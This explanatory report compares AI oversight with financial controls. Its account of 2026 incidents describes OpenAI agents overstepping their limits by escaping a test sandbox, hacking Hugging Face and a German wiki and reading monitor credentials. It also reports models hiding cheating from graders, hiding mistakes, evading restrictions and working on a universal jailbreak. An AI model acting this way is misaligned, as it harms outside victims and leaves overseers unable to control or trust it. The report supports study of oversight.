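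The greatest difference from finance is that an AI model may itself try to get around its controls, which Knight's router never did. OpenAI found that some of its models had tried to erase or alter records of their work to hide cheating from an automatic grader. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its monitors use, and it found little sign of efforts to deceive human reviewers. But developers still have to design controls on the assumption that a capable model may look for weak points in them.

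### The Hugging Face break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they exchanged messages through a shared internal service and got onto the internet. Between July 11 and July 13, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they inferred that it might hold answers to the test. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

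Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. About 700 agents attacked it directly, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), which cites the research institute METR.

The test itself was part of the problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes accidentally rewarded models for getting around obstacles in unintended ways. Better filters would not have removed the habit this training taught.

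OpenAI's staff had three chances to notice the danger beforehand. In late May, one team saw an agent using the message board and found that some agents had reached the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run and the message board. The employees on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

On July 5, after heavy activity by the agents crashed the shared service, staff found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. They fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. The leaders handling the problem did not understand why the message board mattered, although colleagues had seen it in May. Knight had likewise repaired one faulty system in 2011 without checking the others.

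Hugging Face discovered the break-in and announced it on July 16. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already gone to the police, without knowing that the attacker was an OpenAI model. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

By July 19, the agents had also gained control of part of OpenAI's network. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The tool flagged unusual activity that day. On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

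OpenAI stopped the active ExploitGym tests shortly after investigating the alert, but took longer to shut down the whole family of models behind the attack. Staff reported that they had finished by July 23, then found another version and shut it down on July 29. An inventory like the one the PRA expects of banks might have helped. OpenAI is now building a tool that can stop all tests of a given type across the company, which suggests that it lacked a good one in July.

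### The safeguards that were not running

OpenAI had good reason to turn off the classifiers that stop customers from using its models for dangerous hacking, because the test was meant to measure what the models could do without them. A trading firm may also have to lift some of a program's limits to learn how it behaves in a market crash. EU and UK rules require the firm to run such tests away from live markets, so the isolation has to hold when the other controls are off.

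The lack of chain-of-thought monitoring is harder to defend, because software that only reads a model's reasoning and alerts staff need not interfere with the measurement. OpenAI was already using such monitors on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. Knight's account limit was likewise not connected to the activity that went wrong. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

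### The incidents that came out later

| Incident | Who found it | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | Hugging Face found the attack, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents | Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, and OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21 |
| Takeover of a German wiki, from May 2026 | Outside researchers, though OpenAI already knew | The researchers published a report on September 4 |
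| Six cases of misbehaviour, the earliest in October 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI disclosed them on September 16 |
| Access to an Australian Medicare portal, June 2026 | OpenAI did not know for months | The Australian government revealed it in September |
| Unexpected activity on US government websites | OpenAI and the research lab Transluce, in separate reviews | Both published findings on September 25 |

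Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) reports that two researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found more than 15,000 edits by agents on the wiki, a German-language site for programmers. The agents were using the site to share ways to cheat on tasks and avoid OpenAI's restrictions. The site's moderator had started deleting the pages in June, so the first person to act against the agents probably had no connection to OpenAI.

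Unnamed people told Reuters that OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks and that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged one.

OpenAI explained its silence by saying that it had handled the wiki incident as misalignment, meaning unwanted behaviour by a model, and had already published similar cases. It had handled the Hugging Face incident as a security breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts this distinction, since only the Hugging Face break-in had security consequences for another company. The distinction is a fair reason to use different procedures, but a poor reason for not publicly acknowledging that agents had taken over somebody else's website.

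In the six cases of September 16, the models' behaviour included hiding mistakes, inventing missing data and uploading files to public websites without asking. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says the behaviour was observed in the previous six months, but *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) dates the earliest case to October. The dates may differ because OpenAI noticed some of the behaviour long after it happened. Kai Chen, a research lead at the company, attributed the incidents to inadequate security controls and to models that had improved faster than OpenAI expected. Many security experts put more weight on the controls and thought that basic ones could have prevented many of the incidents.

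OpenAI also set itself deadlines for future disclosures. It will report simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving other organisations will generally take longer, although OpenAI may publish an early notice. There are good reasons for the extra time, such as letting a victim repair a flaw before others hear of it, but the public may wait longest to hear about the cases that affect outsiders. The deadlines are voluntary, and OpenAI decides which one applies.

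A deadline cannot help if the developer has not noticed the incident. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that an agent reached public and non-public files on the Australian government's portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI did not know for months, and the Australian prime minister called the situation "obviously unacceptable", according to *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026). The government may have been slow too. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that show delays and worries in Canberra.

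The activity on American government websites was less serious. OpenAI reported that its agents had used public information from the Census Bureau and two SEC websites, and found no sign that they had used SEC credentials or changed anything. Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, add that Transluce found that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had made a crude, unsuccessful attempt to hack a Department of Education site. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked" in disclosing incidents, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026).

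In the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026) argue that under voluntary self-policing, developers share what they want and hide the rest. The three are not neutral, since they draw on experience inside a frontier lab and helping AI whistleblowers. They point out that OpenAI disclosed the July attack only after Hugging Face had announced it, but by OpenAI's account it had learned of its own role only the day before. The German wiki incident is much stronger evidence for their argument, because OpenAI knew about it and did not publish it.

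### What outside testers have found

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from helping with hacking. Its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single technique that produced forbidden answers to all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the institute could not confirm that the final version worked because the copy it received had a configuration problem.

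Six hours of specialist work would deter many casual users but not a determined criminal group. The result shows that a small outside team could find a serious gap quickly and that repairs need to be tested too, but it does not show how often ordinary attempts succeed. The institute tried to defeat the safeguards, whereas Merrill Lynch's reviewers checked only that the firm's filter ran as designed.

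However, the institute was testing safeguards for customers, and the July incident happened during internal tests in which OpenAI had turned those safeguards off. Even if the public product had passed perfectly, the institute would have learned nothing about the sandbox or who responded to its alarms. An outside tester can miss a whole part of the business, just as TD's software missed most of the bank's payments.

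The most detailed outside look at OpenAI's internal testing came after the break-in, when two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they note. They examined the models' behaviour, not the whole of OpenAI's security, and how much outside assessors may see has since been disputed.

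### Evidence that the safeguards have improved

OpenAI has made large changes since July. It paused some of its training, at what it describes as significant cost, and put more barriers between its tests and the internet. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. On June 27, by contrast, the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal use of its models with tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

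OpenAI has also measured the effect of some safeguards. When it repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its public product, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. The reviewing model from its coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each sample of the July activity that OpenAI tested. OpenAI separately tested a new monitoring system by replaying a small set of earlier cases in which a model had misbehaved. The system caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and those it missed were all judged low severity.

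These results are encouraging, and a 100-fold reduction is too large to dismiss. But OpenAI ran the tests itself, on failures it already knew about. It had also adjusted its monitors to recognise the kind of behaviour seen in July, so the claim that they would have given a day's warning rests partly on familiar cases. One of the "low-severity" misses involved a model that tried and failed to access other employees' computing resources, which another reviewer might have judged more harshly. An outside team could make the evidence much stronger by testing the monitors on cases OpenAI had not seen.

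### The five questions applied to OpenAI

OpenAI's controls had some successes. Its network rules initially blocked at least one agent from reaching the internet, and some agents refused to join the attack after reading the message board, apparently because of their training. As in finance, such successes are hard to count. OpenAI's public filters may block a great many harmful requests every day without anyone outside the company knowing.

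The sandbox had flaws that nobody knew about, the monitors were not connected, and staff misjudged the alarms that did go off. Only the first of these failures is specific to advanced AI. Knight also had missed warnings and an unconnected control, so a competent inspector with banking experience could have asked OpenAI useful questions before July, such as which monitors covered the tests that ran with other safeguards turned off.

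OpenAI's staff found several of the gaps, some of them early, and so did better than Merrill Lynch. But early discovery was not enough, because the people who saw the message board in May could not or did not get the tests stopped. TD's employees had the same difficulty for much longer. Although OpenAI's technical staff were well placed to understand the danger, the incidents give little support to the claim that a firm with good controls needs no outside check.

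Outsiders contributed a lot without having any power over OpenAI. OpenAI could compare Hugging Face's announcement with its own evidence, volunteers uncovered the wiki, and Transluce gave OpenAI new details about activity on government websites. OpenAI announced its reporting deadlines 12 days after the Reuters story. Public authorities mostly got involved later. Alabama's attorney general, for example, sent OpenAI a subpoena in August. This record supports giving private researchers a large role, but they depended on traces that the agents had left on the open internet and could not have found an incident that stayed inside OpenAI's network.

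The outsiders were also late, as the wiki researchers found edits that had begun more than three months earlier. Transluce could not clearly attribute to OpenAI some of the activity it found. Outside testing can also create dangers, since an independent tester may run the same hazardous tests with safeguards turned down. OpenAI plans to review how it agrees with such testers on isolation, monitoring and stopping rules.

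### Where finance is a weak guide

The finance cases cover more than a decade and many firms, while most of the public detail about AI agents comes from OpenAI over a few months. Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their models hacked real systems during tests. A developer that investigates thoroughly and publishes the results may look worse than one that does neither, so counting disclosed incidents is a bad way to compare developers, at least until they all have to report the same things.

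The harm is also hard to compare. Knight's loss was known in dollars within days. The known damage from the agents was limited, and *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the break-in as the most severe case OpenAI has identified. The main worry is what more capable agents might do to a hospital or a power grid, and we can't determine how likely that is from past losses.

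Controls on AI can also go out of date without anyone changing them. A $4 billion limit on a basket of shares will still stop a $5 billion basket next year unless somebody alters the software, but a sandbox that holds one AI model may not hold the next. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the incident, and the agents got out by finding flaws the testers had not known about. A successful test is therefore good evidence only for models of similar ability, which weakens an outside auditor's certificate as much as a developer's own assurances. The FCA could reasonably leave seven years between its reviews of trading algorithms if firms' controls changed slowly. An AI developer may need a new examination for each major model, including those it never intends to release, since an unreleased research model did most of the damage in July.

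## The 2026 White House accord and the laws that require audits

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Donald Trump in which they promised to hire outside auditors. The accord came ten weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. None of the six companies can consistently argue any longer that a developer with good controls needs no outside check. The dispute is now about who should do the checking and what powers they should have.

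### Who still favours self-policing

Trump endorsed self-policing most strongly, telling reporters that AI firms should police themselves (Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). He also praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" and compared the accord to a constitution (Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

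None of these statements quite amounts to a claim that internal safeguards are enough, and the document Trump signed provides for outside auditors. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* still calls the accord a self-regulatory framework. That is fair, because the companies hire the auditors and the accord doesn't empower any authority to punish a company for a bad audit result.

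The companies were more guarded than Trump. The joint declaration they signed with him states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". That statement leaves open who may inspect their work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start".

Some of them had already proposed outside checks. Amodei wanted AI companies to give outside teams "employee-like access" to verify their safety practices, and Musk suggested that rival developers, including Chinese ones, test each other's models before release (Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Rivals have the skills and a strong incentive to look for faults, but they also have a reason to exaggerate what they find. Few developers would want to show a competitor an unreleased model.

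The best evidence for companies' own controls comes from Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley who argues against relying on them alone. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis describes how Microsoft, which did not sign the accord, reviews sensitive uses of its AI. Its reviewers have handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, including 450 in the past year. They once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras, which shows that an internal committee can turn down business. The case count does not measure how often the committee approved something it should have refused, and Gadinis concludes that companies cannot themselves supply independent proof that they followed their own process.

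### One page of promises

The accord consists of one page of text and one of signatures. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not hack into systems or use them in unintended ways.
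2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and president Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Amodei and Musk signed for their own companies. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements. The text leaves open the possibility that its measures could become law later. A company that breaks a public promise can still face action from the Federal Trade Commission, which polices firms that deceive consumers. However, the accord's wording is so loose that a breach would often be hard to prove.

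The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who ran the SEC from 2017 to 2020. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a softer promise about the fourth layer, in which each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the same date. (The December statement lists SpaceX, another Musk company, in place of xAI.)

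Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company must hire its auditor a month before it needs any minimum standards. It will also write those standards itself, so it could pass its audit by setting easy ones.

In October the task force also told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Companies that want government contracts or goodwill may take such a warning seriously even without a law behind it. But officials can drop an informal demand without explanation, which makes it hard for outsiders to know whether a company has met it.

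### Controls that operate as intended

Auditors under the accord have almost the same task as the reviewers at Merrill Lynch and Knight, who checked whether existing controls worked but not whether they were adequate. An auditor who keeps to the accord's wording could confirm that a classifier blocks every request above the developer's chosen threshold without asking whether the threshold is sensible.

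The accord leaves that choice entirely to the companies, although they agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. If they produce a common standard, auditors will have a firmer basis for their checks. Until then, the third layer mainly covers one job, checking that a control works, and covers it only partly.

It is also unclear whether the first layer covers tests. It applies to "training and deployment", but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The promise to stop models from hacking probably covers tests too, but a careless auditor might examine only the public product.

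Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also does not define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality, and an assessor might even have helped design the controls under review. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial ties, use defined criteria and submit to independent quality review, and their reports to list what they left out.

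Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would gain from rules that favour accredited firms, but her objections are sound. She also warns that expensive audits could shut out smaller developers. She points to a new product from the accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC, which combines a traditional examination of controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Testing every quarter would partly address the problem that a safeguard that works on one model may not work on the next.

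The fourth layer depends on directors hearing bad news and acting on it. The boards of TD and Citigroup's London brokerage seem not to have learned of serious gaps soon enough, and an auditor who reported directly to a board committee might have told them earlier. But Gadinis notes that OpenAI's nonprofit board was designed as a check on its chief executive and failed when it tried to act as one. A committee that hears about a danger may therefore still lose an argument with management.

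None of the four layers requires a company to publish the auditor's findings or send them to the government. Knight's consultant, by contrast, had to report to the SEC as well as the firm and could insist on repairs. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The tools she listed included mandatory repairs and a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, but the accord has neither.

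### Laws in three states and Europe

State laws bind developers whether or not they have signed anything. In California, companies design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the supporting evidence, and public bodies have the power to verify the companies' claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that this approach suits a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules but has already caused documented harm. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days. They must also describe how they use outside assessors, but the law does not require an audit.

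New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That deadline is much shorter than those OpenAI has set for itself, though it applies only to critical incidents. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million, at most 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she announced an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers.

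With SB 315, Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits don't begin until 2028, and a developer may release several major models before then. Still, the advantage of a legal duty is that a company cannot abandon it when an audit becomes inconvenient, and that every large competitor has to bear the same cost.

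Gadinis wrote in September 2026 that California had just "registered the inspectors". He did not name the law, but the phrase fits AB 1405, a bill whose 2025 version required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let people report misconduct by them. Enrolment would make auditors easier to hold accountable, but it would not oblige developers to hire one. The 2025 version of another California bill, SB 813, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. That protection would encourage developers to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier.

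The European Union's AI Act gives a public authority, the European Commission, stronger powers. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and request access to its source code. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

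These powers resemble the PRA's right to order a skilled person review, which it used late at Citigroup. Their effectiveness will depend largely on whether the Commission examines developers before an accident. Gadinis argues that the EU copied most of its system from what AI companies were already doing. If so, the companies know a good deal about designing controls, and the law mainly adds the power to make them show that the controls exist.

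A federal audit requirement for AI developers was still only a bill in September 2026. The FRONTIER Act, House bill 9925, would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits, with outside evaluators working inside the development process. OpenAI backed that part of the bill, the first time it had supported a federal mandate for outside assessment (CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). OpenAI could support an audit law out of self-interest, since the law would also bind its rivals. A developer that delays a release for an audit faces the same competitive pressure as the brokers that refused naked access.

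| Measure | Legal force | Main outside check | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | Auditor or evaluator hired by the company | Hire by December 31, 2026; no date to finish |
| California SB 53 | Law | Published frameworks and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Law | Published frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours | From January 1, 2027 |
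| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Annual independent audit | Audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Law | Commission can demand information and evaluate models | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Independent audits and embedded evaluators | Before Congress in September 2026 |

### A FINRA for AI

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, wants a new body, modeled on FINRA, to test frontier models. Under the plan he published in July 2026, developers would submit a model up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later required for releasing a model in the United States. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the White House was reviewing a similar idea within days. By September, Anthropic, Google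 and OpenAI were discussing such a body among themselves.

American brokers that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and its members fund it. FINRA writes rules for them, examines them, and can fine or expel them. The SEC supervises FINRA. Most of FINRA's rules need the SEC's approval, and the SEC also inspects FINRA's work and hears appeals from brokers that FINRA has punished.

FINRA's example therefore offers little support for replacing a public authority with private checks. It does support sharing the work, with industry money paying for most of the routine examinations. That fits the most modest version of the replacement claim, in which the public supervisor remains but does less. The AI body would have no public authority behind it in its voluntary phase, and a developer that disliked its findings could leave. Only a law could make passing its tests a condition of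 release.

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* (Steele, 2026), Graham Steele accepts that a self-regulatory body could have a narrow role but argues that it cannot replace public oversight. He also fears a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. The largest developers might, for example, shape tests that only they can afford to pass. His conclusion matches the experience of finance, although oversight can fail even with a public authority at the top. The OCC, for example, went a long time without noticing the gap in TD's monitoring.

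Funding is the most obvious weakness of the FINRA model. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares it with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated their debt. FINRA tries to address this with a board on which public members outnumber industry representatives, but public members' interests can shift too. The article proposes that only money from outside the industry pay for writing the standards, while AI companies pay for shared testing equipment. This would address the most serious conflict of interest, because whoever writes the standards decides what counts as safe.

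An AI tester would also hold secrets unlike any that FINRA handles. Its findings could reveal how to misuse a model, and its early access to every leading developer's models would make it a target for spies. Keeping everything classified would protect the findings but leave the public unable to judge the tester. Foreign governments may not trust an American body that American companies fund.

### The accountants' answer

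Gadinis objects to all the plans for a federal regulator, including the Treasury's version of a FINRA for AI, which he says would report to a Treasury official. He argues that since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. The president, who posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", could dismiss a regulator who disagreed with him. This is a serious argument against relying on one federal office. It is weaker against state laws, because governors and state attorneys general do not work for the president, though Congress could override those laws.

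He proposes that an independent board write a standard for frontier developers and that auditors verify that each developer has followed it. The model is international accounting. In 1973, accountants' professional bodies set up a committee to write common standards, and the profession ran it for a quarter of a century. The SEC then refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed. In 2001, it became a board independent of the industry that funded it, and its members became full-time and gave up their positions at firms. Since 2009, a group of public authorities that includes the SEC has been able to veto appointments to the board, but has no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the board's standards.

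This is the best argument for the moderate version of the claim, that private auditors are enough. A similar board for AI would fix the accord's largest defect, because developers would no longer set their own standard. But the accountants' board also relied heavily on public power. It became independent because a regulator would not otherwise accept its work, and its standards matter because governments require companies to follow them. The process also took 28 years, which is far too long for AI, although a new board could be independent from the start.

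The auditors' own history is less encouraging. Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in 2000. Desai worries about much the same conflict when assessors also advise the developer. Good accounting standards had not been enough to make the auditors apply them honestly. Congress responded in 2002 by ending the American audit profession's self-regulation and creating a board, under the SEC, to inspect the firms that audit public companies.

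Financial and AI auditors also measure different things. An accountant can count a company's cash and compare the total with its books. Experts do not yet agree on how to measure whether a frontier model is safe, and the Council on Foreign Relations article notes that a certificate issued on one date gives little information about a system that keeps changing. Gadinis's auditors could avoid part of this difficulty by checking procedures instead, such as whether a developer ran its monitors on every test. That check would have exposed OpenAI's unmonitored runs, but somebody would still have to test directly whether the monitors were good enough.

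### Who would do the work

A government examiner needs enough time and skilled staff to be effective. In June 2026, Trump asked developers to voluntarily let the government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before release (Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026)). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal to make such tests compulsory. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office, would run the tests. It could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline.

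The institute concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. Suppose CAISI can finish two reviews a month and developers submit five models. Three would reach the public without a completed review, even though every developer had obeyed the law. A longer deadline would help, but developers could then fairly complain that a short-staffed office was delaying their products. This is a practical reason to let private assessors do some of the testing, as long as the public authority chooses or approves them.

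However, private assessors draw on the same small pool of people. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one contributor has joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. Such moves are not improper, and they spread knowledge of how developers work. But they make independence harder to define, and strict cooling-off periods could leave an auditor with too few people who understand the models.

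An auditor's expertise is of limited use without access to what is being audited. AI companies currently decide for each release what outsiders may examine, usually under a confidentiality agreement, and the accord does not change this. A bank cannot refuse to show an examiner its payment records, but a developer that hires an auditor by December 31 can still negotiate which models, records and staff the auditor may see.

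## OpenAI's outside assessors: how much an auditor may see

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would assess its safety work from inside the company. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI presents the programme as a way of keeping its commitments under the White House accord. By early December, one of the four organisations, Apollo Research, was complaining publicly that OpenAI was showing it far less than expected. The two disagree about assessor access, meaning the models, records, staff and tools that an outside assessor may examine. Their dispute gives an early idea of what an auditor can expect when the developer sets the terms.

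### Why assessors wanted to work inside

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI let METR (2026) send requests to its GPT-5.6 Sol model and read the model's raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied a "railfree" version and updated written answers to a questionnaire about its safety claims. However, METR could not ask engineers in person which tests the monitors covered.

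*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, little information about it and little time, which can make their results less reliable. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means.

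Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the final version is not enough. A model may do harm inside the company long before its release. Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every use. And a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

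The attack on Hugging Face supports the first two reasons well, because it began in internal tests that OpenAI's monitors did not cover.

On September 12, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. The company already used outside testers, and its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had listed protection against blind spots among the benefits of such testing.

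### What the four assessors agreed to do

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the four organisations and sets out protocols for their work, including rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The assessors have quite different jobs.

| Assessor | Subject | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
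| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a possible further test of its monitors | METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; one public report |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

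Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for successful results. OpenAI had already found that its agents sometimes learned from such rewards to get around obstacles in unintended ways, so METR has good reason to examine this training for behaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed.

Apollo has the broadest question. It wants to know whether models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to keep them, or their successors, under control. A model might, for example, secretly weaken the monitor that will watch the next model. Apollo is to assess four claims:

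1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Demanding tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke it, do not produce subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

These claims closely match those that Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) proposed six weeks before the announcement, so OpenAI accepted an outsider's questions rather than writing easier ones. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because a record with no subversion attempts is little evidence of good behaviour if the monitors cannot recognise subversion. Similarly, TD Bank's short queue of alerts was no evidence that its customers were honest.

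The assessment has two stages. For the first, OpenAI promised access to selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), training data, test results, monitoring systems and the behaviour those systems had flagged. It also promised computing power and conversations with researchers. Apollo plans one report on what the training rewards and another on tests, internal use and detection.

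Even before the December dispute, critics thought these terms fell short of Altman's promise. An employee can ask a colleague a question over lunch. But according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring OpenAI in before discussing anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, one of the two researchers who exposed the German wiki incident, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages.

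OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors may ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. That right is useful, but assessors have to know whom to ask for. Talking to staff matters because insiders in earlier cases often knew about gaps that a request for documents might have missed. TD's employees knew for years that most payments went unmonitored, and some of OpenAI's staff had seen the agents' message board in May.

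Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz fairly concludes that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible assessors and useful questions, but did not do what Altman had promised.

### "One part of one model's training"

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained in a public post that OpenAI understood the assessment to cover only "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told Axios that the company had "walked the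 walk" on safety.

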